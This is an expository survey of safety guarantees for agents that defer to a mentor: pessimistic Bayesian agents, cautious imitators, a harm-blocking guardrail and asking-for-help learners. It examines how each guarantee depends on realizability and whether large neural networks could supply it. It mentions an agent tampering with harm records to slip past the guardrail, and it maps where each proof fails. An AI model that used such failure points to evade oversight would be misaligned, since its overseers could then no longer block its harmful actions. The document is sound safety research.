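# Overparameterized neural networks and the realizability assumption in mentor-deferring agents

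## The assumption and the question

A mentor-deferring agent is a learning system that can either choose an action itself or let a mentor choose. The mentor is a human or an existing policy that the designers trust, where a policy is a rule for picking actions given what has happened so far. Researchers have proved that several such agents will probably avoid disasters and come to do about as well as the mentor, while asking for help less and less often. The proofs assume realizability, which means that the true explanation is among those the agent can consider. This looks far-fetched for a program that models a human being or the world at large. But practical agents run on neural networks, and the largest of these can represent an enormous range of functions. A large enough network might therefore bring the assumption close enough to the truth for the proofs to carry over, but whether it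 does is still an open question.

### An agent that can ask

Most learning agents improve by trial and error, which works poorly when a single error can be irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the examples of an AI doctor supervised by a human doctor and a robotic vehicle whose human driver can take over. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good result in this case unless the agent can ask someone who knows.

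In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent for this situation. It starts with a collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from which actions, and gives each one a probability. As the agent gains experience, probability shifts towards the models that predicted it well. Before acting, the agent builds a top set by adding models, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold, say 95 percent. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward across the top set, which is why Cohen and Hutter call it pessimistic.

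To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, in proportion to their current probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The agent defers to the mentor, who picks the action, if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin or if that worst-case estimate is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event, as long as a program of limited complexity could recognize that event. So a catastrophe that the mentor would never cause will probably never happen. They also prove that the value of the agent's policy ends up at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor falls to zero.

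A related agent uses no rewards and just tries to act as the mentor would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) illustrates it with a travel agency. The mentor picks restaurant features for three clients, each of whom quits once the choices clearly fail to match their tastes. The agent has about half a million models of the mentor. It makes each possible choice with the lowest probability that any model in its top set assigns to that choice, and it asks the mentor with the remaining probability, so it asks more when the models disagree more. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,300 of which call for a recommendation, the agent asked about 487 times on average across twenty runs, and no client quit. The example was built so that the mentor's real policy was among the half-million models in every run.

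### A straight line and a step

Suppose a mentor watches a pressure gauge that reads from 0 to 1. The mentor keeps a valve shut (setting 0) when the reading is below 0.5 and opens it fully (setting 1) when the reading is 0.5 or higher. The mentor's policy is a step when plotted against the gauge reading. An agent tries to learn this policy, but it can only consider straight lines.

The straight lines are the agent's *model class*. The agent's *prior* is the probability it gives each line before seeing data, and its *posterior* is its probabilities afterwards. *Realizability* is the assumption that the model class contains the truth. It fails here because the step is not one of the lines, and this failure is called *misspecification*. The prior weight on the truth, written w(π) for a policy and w(μ) for an environment, is therefore zero, and it stays at zero because learning from data only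 multiplies prior weights.

*Approximate realizability* is a weaker condition, requiring only that the class contain a model within some distance ε of the truth. Whether a class meets it can depend on how that distance is measured. If gauge readings are spread evenly, the line with the smallest squared error is y = 1.5x − 0.25, which has a root-mean-square error of 0.25. At the step, though, it is wrong by 0.5, half the range of the valve, and no other line has a smaller worst-case error. Someone who wants the valve shut at 0.49 will care more about the worst-case error than the root-mean-square error.

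An *agnostic guarantee* compares the learner with the best model in its class, without assuming that any model in the class is true. Here it would mean that the agent does nearly as well as the best line. But the best line half-opens the valve at 0.49, so an agent that matches it will too.

More data does not help the agent either. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that when the model class does not contain the truth and the data are independent samples, the posterior settles on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. If the agent assumes bell-shaped noise of a fixed size around its line, the closest model is the least-squares line above. As data accumulate, the plausible lines converge on it, so an agent that asks only when its plausible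 models disagree stops asking, even near the step, where it is confidently wrong.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate why the true model matters with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. If one member is right, even if nobody knows which, the committee's highest forecast of harm is a safe upper limit on the real risk. That limit can fail when no member is right, because even the highest forecast could then be far too low.

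### Large networks and what they are unsure of

The obvious remedy is to use a bigger class. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units joined by weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs fit the data. An *overparameterized* network has enough weights to fit its training data exactly in many different ways.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses polynomials to explain why this need not be a problem. A polynomial with many terms can pass through points on a straight line in countless ways, most of which wiggle between the points. If the fitting procedure penalizes higher powers more heavily, it returns the straight line, and it can still fit a curve when the data are curved. In neural networks, much of the preference for some fits over others comes from the architecture and the training procedure without being explicitly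 specified. Researchers call this *implicit bias*.

An agent that asks for help also needs to know what it doesn't know. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the meaning of the word. Uncertainty that more information would remove is called *epistemic*, and a mentor can help with it. The uncertainty in the coin toss is called *aleatoric*.

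The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in networks is to train a *deep ensemble*, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and use their disagreement as the estimate. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) notes that ensembles often have as few as five networks, and that averaging over them reduces the variation due to random starting weights but not the variation due to the particular data sample. Ensembles also have the straight-line problem. If the model class is too narrow, the ensemble's estimate of randomness in the world typically includes its own misfit (*JUCAL*, 2026).

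### Two positions

On one view, wide neural networks come close to satisfying the realizability assumption because they can approximate practically any function, so some setting of the weights lies very near the truth. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish the gap between the truth and the best model in the class from the gap between that model and the one the learner finds. For very flexible learners such as deep networks, they write that a negligible first gap "can safely be assumed", at least if one grants other assumptions, such as that the world doesn't suddenly change. Huang and colleagues also call this gap "usually negligible" for wide overparameterized networks. A learner can still favor simple models within such a large class. Wilson recommends combining a class that rules nothing out with a soft preference for simple members, which is close to what a Bayesian with a simplicity prior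 starts from. When he compared polynomials on three curve-fitting problems, a 15th-order one with a penalty on high powers did at least as well as a 2nd-order one and an unpenalized 15th-order one at every amount of data. If networks behave like this, the class always contains a nearly correct model, and the remaining problem is to find it.

The opposing view is that a function the network could represent is of no use to an agent unless training produces it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "effective function space" for the functions that a network can actually reach, given its data, optimizer and training procedure. In the valve example, suppose the training data contain only readings below 0.3, all with the valve shut. A large network can represent "always shut", "open from 0.5" and "open from 0.9", all of which fit the data perfectly. Implicit bias determines which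 one training produces. If all five networks in an ensemble learn "always shut", they agree at a reading of 0.8, so the agent doesn't ask its mentor and the valve stays shut, even though the class contains the correct function. On this view, the concerns are training and *data coverage*, which is how far the data include the situations the agent will meet or could bring about. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves say that the second gap tends to be large for neural networks, especially where data are sparse.

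Researchers disagree about how far to trust the uncertainty estimates. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that widely used methods understate epistemic uncertainty because they leave out bias, roughly the error that retraining does not average away, and because each method captures only some of the sources of variation. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that the estimates can be trusted locally if they are calibrated, meaning roughly that the stated uncertainty matches the actual error. That is a fair answer for predictions one can check, but it helps a mentor-deferring agent less, because nobody has data to calibrate against in the situations that matter most to it.

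*Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021) argues that assuming the model class contains the truth is reasonable in classification but can give a false impression of accuracy in common regression settings. Even a network that can fit any curve may have the wrong model of the noise around it.

### What the people behind the proofs say

Cohen and Hutter's main example of a model class is the set of all semicomputable world-models, roughly every hypothesis whose probabilities some program can approximate ever more closely from below. They call the realizability assumption "innocuous" for a class this large. That seems right, but nobody can run the resulting agent. They say they cannot ensure a tractable posterior in general, and that the agent is tractable only when the model class is very simple.

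Cohen and colleagues were more worried about realizability two years later. It is the one numbered assumption behind their imitation results, and they call it "infeasible" in many realistic contexts, since a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They leave approximate realizability out of scope and offer only a conjecture that if the best approximation of the mentor in the class rarely produces certain bad events, then plausibly the imitator rarely will either. Even if the class contains the mentor's true policy, the designers have to set a caution parameter well below the prior weight on that policy, and the paper gives no general advice on how to estimate that weight.

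These remarks are compatible because the assumption is harmless for a class too large to compute with, but doubtful for the classes a computer can handle. Large networks seem to offer something in between, a connection Ebtekar and Cohen make explicitly in the most recent of these papers, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026). They describe an agent that hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold. Their proofs still assume that the true environment is in the agent's mixture of models, and the agent is not computable. But they cite work suggesting that deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that considers every computable explanation and favors shorter ones. If so, they write, it may be feasible to adapt existing machine learning techniques to build the agent. They report no experiments.

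Plaut and colleagues (2024) also propose an agent that avoids Bayesian inference. They describe the Bayesian approach as having "tricky requirements", including a prior that contains the true world-model or an approximation to it. Their agent instead relies on similarity between situations, since what the mentor did in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. The algorithm still has to be given the class of policies that the mentor's policy belongs to.

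The guarantees for the Bayesian agents require the model class to contain a true model of either the environment or the mentor. The agent must give that model enough prior weight to keep it in the top set. The class must also contain rival models that fit everything observed so far but predict harm from the next untried step, because these models make a pessimistic agent cautious.

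## How the guarantees use the true model

The proofs of the Bayesian guarantees all start by showing that the true model, if the class contains it, probably never loses much of its posterior weight. They then use this fact in different ways, and one also needs a second model that is deliberately wrong.

### Why the truth keeps its weight

An agent's weight on the true model can fall by chance. Suppose an agent considers two models of a coin and starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. The true model gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the rival gives it 0.8. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule lowers the true model's weight to about 0.38. If it lands tails, the weight rises to about 0.71.

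The reciprocal of that weight, 1/w, starts at 2 and moves to 2.6 after heads or 1.4 after tails. The coin is fair, so the expected value of 1/w after the toss is still 2.

This happens with any set of models that includes the truth. When an observation x arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies 1/w by m(x)/μ(x), where μ(x) is the true model's probability for x and m(x) is the average of all the models' probabilities for x, weighted by their current posterior. Since x occurs with probability μ(x), the expected multiplier is the sum of μ(x) · m(x)/μ(x) over all possible observations. The μ(x) terms cancel, leaving the sum of m(x), which is 1. The expected next value of 1/w therefore always equals its present value, which makes 1/w a *martingale*. The terms cancel only because the model in the denominator is also the process generating the data, so the argument does not apply when the truth is missing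 from the class.

By Doob's inequality, a martingale that cannot go below zero has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter explain this with a bet on 1/w, where w is the truth's weight. If 1/w had more than a 1 percent chance of growing a hundredfold, someone could buy a share in it, sell only after a hundredfold rise, and make money on average, which is impossible with a martingale. So there is at most a 1 percent chance that the truth's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its prior weight. This bound covers the whole infinite run and holds whatever policy picks the actions.

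The rule cannot be improved much. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true model assigns a small probability to a particular first observation, a rival model assigns it probability 1, and both models make the same predictions afterwards. If the small probability is 1 percent and the true model starts with little weight, then 1 percent of the time its weight falls to about a hundredth of its prior value and stays there.

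That example also shows that the martingale argument doesn't guarantee that the true model will outweigh its rivals. A rival that makes the same predictions as the true model will keep its share of the weight forever, and Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on this.

### The pessimistic agent needs a second model

The pessimistic agent's top set has a threshold β. The models left out together have less than 1 − β of the weight, so any model with more than that must be in the set. With β at 0.95, for example, a model with 6 percent of the weight is always in the set.

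Having the true model in the top set does not by itself prevent a disaster. Suppose the agent controls the valve from the earlier example and earns reward for the amount of fluid that passes through. Suppose also that opening the valve at high pressure floods a building, which the reward doesn't take into account. The true model correctly predicts a high reward for opening the valve, so if it were the only model in the class, the agent would flood the building.

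A second model, which Cohen and Hutter call μ_E, deters the agent. Here E is some event, such as the flood. The model μ_E matches the true environment μ exactly until E happens, and then it predicts zero reward forever. This prediction may well be false, since the real rewards might continue as before.

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E have made identical predictions, so no data can favor one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ).
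2. By the martingale argument, μ probably keeps most of its prior weight or at least a fair fraction of it. So μ_E does too.
3. If the weight of μ_E stays above 1 − β, μ_E stays in the top set. Any plan that causes E with its next action then has a worst-case value of zero.
4. If some other plan has a worst-case value above zero, the agent prefers that plan. If every plan is worth zero in the worst case, the agent has to ask the mentor. Either way, it does not cause E itself.

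The only thing that can go wrong is that μ loses so much weight that c_E · w(μ | data) falls to 1 − β or below. Doob's inequality limits the probability of this to

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

This is the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. Suppose the true model μ has a prior weight of one in a million and μ_E has a hundredth of that, so w(μ) = 10⁻⁶ and c_E = 10⁻². A failure probability of 1 percent then requires 1 − β = 10⁻¹⁰, which means the agent must take into account every model needed to cover 99.99999999 percent of its beliefs. With β at 0.95, the upper bound on the failure probability is five million, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

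Since c_E · w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E, the bound equals (1 − β)/w(μ_E). The designers therefore have to set β according to the prior weight of this false, frightening model. A value of 10⁻² for c_E is generous. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, that value leaves fewer than seven bits to describe the event and the loss of reward. If the description took a hundred extra bits, c_E would be about 10⁻³⁰, and 1 − β would have to shrink in proportion.

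The designers therefore don't have to specify the disaster, but they do have to guess how complicated it is. They only have to guess once, because if μ keeps enough weight to protect against an event with a given c_E, the same weight also protects against every event with a larger c_E. The failure probabilities therefore don't add up across disasters.

Cohen and Hutter suggest that w(μ) is "less of a bother than it appears", because the mentor could act alone for a while at the start and the agent could then use the resulting posterior as its prior. This helps. If the warm-up raised the true model's weight from one in a million to one half, the required 1 − β in the example would rise from 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. But the warm-up can't raise c_E. A mentor who never causes E provides no data that distinguish μ_E from μ, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value however long the mentor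 acts.

The class also has to contain μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. If one program can simulate μ within those limits and another can check at each step whether E has happened, a program that does both also stays within them. They point out that any class would work if, for every model ν it contains, it also contains ν_E, the version that predicts zero reward after E. This condition is separate from realizability, and a class can easily meet only one of the two.

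The performance results require the true environment to be among the agent's world-models and the mentor's policy to be in a separate class of mentor-models. The proof is by contradiction, and starts by assuming that the mentor's policy keeps being worth clearly more than the agent's own. Neither true model ever loses all its weight, so the agent keeps sampling both together with some minimum probability and therefore keeps asking the mentor. Each time it asks, it sees where the mentor's actions lead, and models that predict this badly drop out of the top set. Eventually the agent's worst-case estimate would be higher for the mentor's next few actions than for its own plan, which is impossible because the agent already picks the plan with the best worst-case estimate. Any advantage the mentor still has must therefore lie further and further in the future, where discounting shrinks it to nothing.

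This shows that the agent eventually catches up with the mentor, but not when. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general. The agent also doesn't become a copy of the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. The agent can change how often familiar events happen, though it avoids events that have never happened.

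### The cautious imitator

For an agent that should behave like its mentor, Cohen and colleagues apply caution to probabilities instead of rewards. Suppose the imitator's top set contains three policies, which give "left" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 and "right" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the three policies gives it, so it goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.1. It asks the mentor with the remaining probability of 0.3.

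The imitator's rule for the top set differs slightly from the pessimistic agent's. A policy gets in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it. A smaller α lets in more policies and makes the imitator more cautious.

The martingale argument then shows that the mentor's real policy stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w(π) (Theorem 2). With w(π) = 10⁻⁶, a 1 percent failure rate requires α = 10⁻⁸. This is a hundred times larger than the 10⁻¹⁰ the pessimistic agent needs, because the imitator doesn't need a second model with its own, smaller weight.

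Theorem 1 shows that the cubes of the imitator's asking probabilities, summed over an infinite run, have a finite expected total. The proof first shows that when a learner sees every outcome, the squared disagreement among its top models has a finite total. The imitator learns about the mentor only when it asks, so the squared disagreement is multiplied by the probability of asking. That probability equals the disagreement, so the result is a cube. The imitator may still keep asking forever. If its probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would have a finite total, but it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The bound on the total can also be very large when the mentor's policy has little prior weight.

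The central step of Theorem 5, the safety result, is simple arithmetic. If the mentor's real policy is in the top set, the lowest probability the set gives an action cannot be higher than the mentor's. So the imitator is no more likely than the mentor to take any given action on its own. With some probability θ, it asks the mentor to choose instead, which adds at most θ times the mentor's probability. Overall, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the mentor. If the first of the three policies above is the mentor's, the total probability of going left is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81, which is within the limit of 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91.

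The product of these factors over a run limits how much more likely the imitator can make any sequence of events than the mentor would, as long as the environment and the mentor react to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The factors approach 1 as the imitator asks the mentor less often. Cohen and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on the probability of a bad event. That limit goes to zero as the event becomes less likely under the mentor.

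But it goes to zero extremely slowly. With two actions, a prior weight of one half on the mentor's policy, α = 0.005 and a run of 100 steps, the formula gives no useful bound on an event unless the mentor would cause it with a probability below about 10⁻⁹²⁰⁰. For a run this short, a better bound comes from the fact that no factor can exceed 2, so the event is at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. The guarantee is much more useful for things the mentor would never do, because any multiple of zero is zero.

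### A bound on the risk of harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same martingale for a guardrail, which checks the actions that another agent proposes. Each model in its class, which they call a theory, gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail uses the imitator's rule to choose a top set of theories, and it blocks the action if any theory in that set gives a probability of harm above a limit C.

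If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, that theory stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As in the committee example, the highest forecast in the set is then a safe upper limit, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't need μ_E because the theories forecast harm directly, while the pessimistic agent's models forecast only observations and rewards.

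The drawback is that someone has to supply data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They do consider the case where an agent could tamper with the records. One theory might be about whether harm has occurred, and another only about whether the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions and the ratio of their weights stays the same, as with μ and μ_E. A small enough α will probably keep both in the top set. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

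They also prove a simpler result for independent samples from a fixed process. In that setting, the true theory eventually gets nearly all the weight, so it is enough to check the theory with the highest product of weight and forecast harm. But this holds only after an unknown amount of data, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, since its earlier choices affect what it sees.

To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues built an "exploding bandit", a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten levers, or arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, but the list of which features are valuable is hidden. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and random noise is added to each reward. The agent starts by considering all 1,024 possible lists equally likely, so the true list is among them by construction. The bandit explodes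 and the episode ends if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which is set near the average reward that the best arm typically gives. The most rewarding arms therefore tend to be the most dangerous. Episodes last at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and the bandit often exploded. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it performed about as well as a much simpler guardrail that averages the harm forecasts over the whole posterior, doing better in some settings and worse in others. The theorem doesn't help in the middle of this range, because with 1,024 equally likely lists, a 99 percent guarantee requires α below about 10⁻⁵.

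In a separate test with random actions and no explosions, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened considerably more often than the theorem guarantees. But among actions with a true risk of 50 percent, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters least.

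A guardrail that was given the true theory still allowed many explosions at the loose limit of C = 0.1, because 25 pulls with a 10 percent risk each give a 93 percent chance of exploding. The theorem bounds the error in each forecast, but the designers still have to choose a limit strict enough for the whole run.

The bandit example shows that caution can have large downsides even when realizability holds exactly and the model class is tiny, but it doesn't cover cases where the class lacks the true model. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether bounds based on partial explanations could remove the need for a single model that gets everything right.

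### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues proposed an agent that uses no posterior. At each step it sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiplying these together gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Even so, as the run gets longer, the gap between the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run and the agent's goes to zero, and so does the fraction of steps on which the agent asks.

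One assumption behind this is *local generalization*. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, instead of doing what the mentor would do in the present one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a fixed number. If L is 2 and the situations are 0.01 apart, copying lowers that chance by at most two percentage points. The agent doesn't need to know L.

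In the valve example, the assumption allows the mentor's policy to jump from shut to open at a reading of 0.5, but the danger of opening the valve can't change abruptly there. Because 0.499 is so close to 0.5, where the mentor opens the valve, opening it at 0.499 must be almost as safe as keeping it shut. If opening the valve just below 0.5 always burst a pipe, the assumption would fail.

Similarity isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that without some further restriction, any algorithm that asks on a vanishing fraction of steps can do arbitrarily badly, even if the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe. So they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure this in two ways:

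- The *VC dimension* of a class with two actions is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign actions in every possible combination. If this is finite, the guarantee holds provided the inputs are random enough not to concentrate on a few points.
- The *Littlestone dimension* is, roughly, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force by choosing each input after seeing how the learner has done so far. If this is finite, the inputs can be anything.

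The valve mentor has a threshold policy. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, since no threshold opens the valve at a low reading and shuts it at a higher one. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing readings ever closer to the threshold. The guarantee therefore covers this simple mentor only if the readings are spread out enough.

The 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in settings where some actions can't be undone. They convert an ordinary learner, which finds out the right answer after every step, into one that finds out only when it asks. They then add a rule that the agent asks the mentor in unfamiliar situations instead of trusting the learner. The known class limits how often the learner is wrong, while local generalization limits the damage from each mistake. Finally, they show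 that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The agent's average shortfall can take a very long time to shrink. The bound on its total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

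### Where each proof breaks

The table shows the step that fails under each of three conditions.

| Guarantee | The truth is missing | The truth has a tiny weight | Harm-predicting rivals are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | The martingale argument, and with it the claim that μ_E keeps its weight | The bound exceeds 1 unless β is extremely close to 1 | No model gives the disaster a worst-case value of zero |
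| Cautious imitator | The lowest probability in the top set can exceed the mentor's | The mentor's policy may drop out of the top set unless α is tiny | Nothing fails, since the proof uses none |
| Harm guardrail | The highest forecast can be below the real risk | The true theory may drop out of the top set unless α is tiny | Nothing fails, if the true theory forecasts harm correctly |
| Plaut and colleagues | The limit on how often the learner is wrong | No weights are involved; the dimension of the class matters instead | Nothing fails, since distance from past situations triggers the questions |

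A nearly true model does not automatically restore the imitator's safety guarantee. Suppose the mentor would never take a certain action, but every policy in the imitator's top set gives it a probability of 0.1 percent. By most measures these policies are very close to the mentor's. Yet over a thousand opportunities to act on its own, the imitator has a 63 percent chance of taking the action at least once. The safety proof multiplies the mentor's probability by a factor, and zero times any factor is still zero, so the proof does not cover this case. An approximate version of the theorem would have to allow for errors that add up over the run, or measure closeness in a way that treats "never" as very different from "rarely".

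A tiny weight is a less fundamental problem, because the theorems remain true. Designers can compensate with a stricter β or α if they know roughly how small the weight is. But a stricter setting also admits more false models, and their differing predictions make the imitator query the mentor more often and the guardrail block more often.

The missing rivals are a problem for the pessimistic agent even when its class contains μ and gives it plenty of weight. A network large enough to represent μ could probably represent μ_E as well. But the two models fit the data equally well as long as E has never happened, so the data cannot raise the weight of μ_E relative to μ. For the agent to give μ_E substantial weight, that weight has to come from the prior, or from whatever serves as a prior when someone trains a network.

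## What network capacity can and cannot supply

The guarantees first require the class to contain a true model; only then does that model's prior weight matter. The universal approximation theorem is the usual reason for thinking that neural networks supply such a model, or something very close to it.

### A network for every continuous target

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the best-known version. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute a sum of the form

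G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N).

Here x is a list of input numbers, each between 0 and 1, and each term of G(x) is one hidden unit with its own weights. The activation function σ can be any continuous function that approaches 0 as its input goes to −∞ and 1 as its input goes to +∞. The theorem states that for any continuous function f of x and any error ε above zero, there are a finite number of units N and a set of weights for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every possible input.

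Hornik (1991) extended this to any activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant, and to any compact set of inputs. For lists of numbers, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary. Later versions cover the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

This gives approximate realizability under a demanding measure of distance, worst-case error, but it doesn't give realizability itself. Cybenko remarks that requiring a finite sum to match a continuous function exactly "is asking for too much".

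The theorem's guarantee also depends on choosing the network after the target and ε, so that it can have as many units and as large weights as it needs. A designer has to choose the network before knowing the target, which is whatever the mentor turns out to do. *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* (Kratsios, Neuman and Petersen, 2026) uses a standard fact about this reversed order. For any fixed number of weights, there is a continuous function with values between 0 and 1 that no ReLU network of that size can match everywhere with an error below 0.5, which is no better than always outputting 0.5.

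The mentor's policy may not be continuous either. The valve mentor switches from shut to open at a reading of 0.5, and every continuous function differs from that policy by at least 0.5 at some reading. But if the agent rounds the network's output to the nearer setting, Cybenko's construction gives a policy that agrees with the mentor except at readings between 0.5 − ε and 0.5, where the agent may open the valve too early.

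For more complicated decisions, Cybenko proves that the region of wrong decisions can be made as small as one likes, but does not establish where it lies. If the local generalization assumption of Plaut and colleagues holds, errors in a narrow region next to the mentor's decision boundary do little harm, because an action that is safe on one side is almost as safe on the other. Without an assumption like this, the wrong decisions could fall where a mistake is fatal.

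A network whose probabilities are within ε of the mentor's may still take an action that the mentor would never take. To keep the chance of this below 1 percent over a million decisions, ε has to be about 10⁻⁸. A designer could restore the exact zeros by adding a final unit that subtracts ε from each probability and sets any negative result to zero. But the unit would also give zero probability to some actions that the mentor takes very rarely. Under Bayes' rule, a model is permanently discarded once something happens that it ruled out, so the modified network would be discarded as soon as the mentor took one of those actions.

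### How many weights

The theorem sets no limit on the size of the network, so in practice it matters how fast that size grows with the input dimension. A function is *Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. If that multiple is 1, the function's values at points about 0.1 apart determine it everywhere to within about 0.1. That takes ten points in one dimension and 10¹⁰ in ten dimensions.

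Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, proved an upper bound on the number of weights needed to approximate functions of d inputs whose derivatives up to order n are no larger than 1. For an error of at most ε, about ε^(−d/n) weights are enough, multiplied by a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on d and n. The construction covers the input cube with overlapping cells and uses a simple polynomial in each. It works because ReLU networks can approximate multiplication with few units. A few units can fold an interval in half, repeated folding produces a sawtooth, a sum of sawtooths approximates x², and products follow from xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²).

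A function that is only Lipschitz has n = 1. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the formula then gives on the order of 10¹⁰ weights.

This number is sufficient but not always necessary. For the lower bound, Yarotsky considers all the functions that have a small bump at some points of a grid and none at the others. A network architecture that can approximate all of them can produce every yes-or-no pattern on the grid, so its VC dimension is at least the number of grid points. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights is at most about W², so with 10¹⁰ grid points, W must be at least about 10⁵.

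Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, showed that some extremely deep networks achieve this better rate. Their number of layers grows in proportion to the number of weights, and their weights have to jump as the target changes smoothly. The minimum goes back up to the order of 10¹⁰ if the weights must vary continuously with the target, or, apart from logarithmic factors, if the depth grows only slowly. The result does not establish whether training would find the weights.

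Large language models have more than ten billion weights, which is enough for the ten-dimensional example, but each extra input multiplies the number needed. The table gives orders of magnitude for Lipschitz functions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Inputs | Worst-case error | Sufficient number of weights | Minimum for any ReLU architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ |
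| 20 | 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁰ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |

The last row uses the error required in the million-decision example. A camera image has thousands of inputs, so nobody can rely on a network being large enough to approximate every Lipschitz function of an image.

Functions with more structure need far fewer hidden units. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measures how much a function oscillates by C_f, the sum of its frequencies, each weighted by its strength. On a ball of radius r, some network with N hidden units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/N. The exponent of N doesn't depend on the number of inputs. If 2rC_f is 10, for example, 10,000 units are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.1. With ten inputs, a network of that size has about 120,000 weights.

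The advantage comes from adjusting the hidden units themselves. Barron proves that if a method only adds up N functions fixed in advance, such as the terms of a polynomial, its squared error can't shrink faster than about N^(−2/d) for all functions in the class. With ten inputs (d = 10), halving that error would take 32 times as many terms, while a network would need only twice as many units.

This result has two limits that matter to an agent. C_f can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, although Barron gives many examples in which it grows only in proportion to that number or its square root. The error is also an average over some probability distribution of inputs, and the network that achieves a low error may differ from one distribution to another. An agent's actions change which situations it meets, so a network that approximates the mentor well in the mentor's usual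 situations may do so poorly in the agent's.

The capacity argument is therefore most convincing when it includes a claim about the mentor. If the mentor's policy is smooth or built from simple parts, some network of practical size is probably close to it on average.

### Exact on the situations the agent meets

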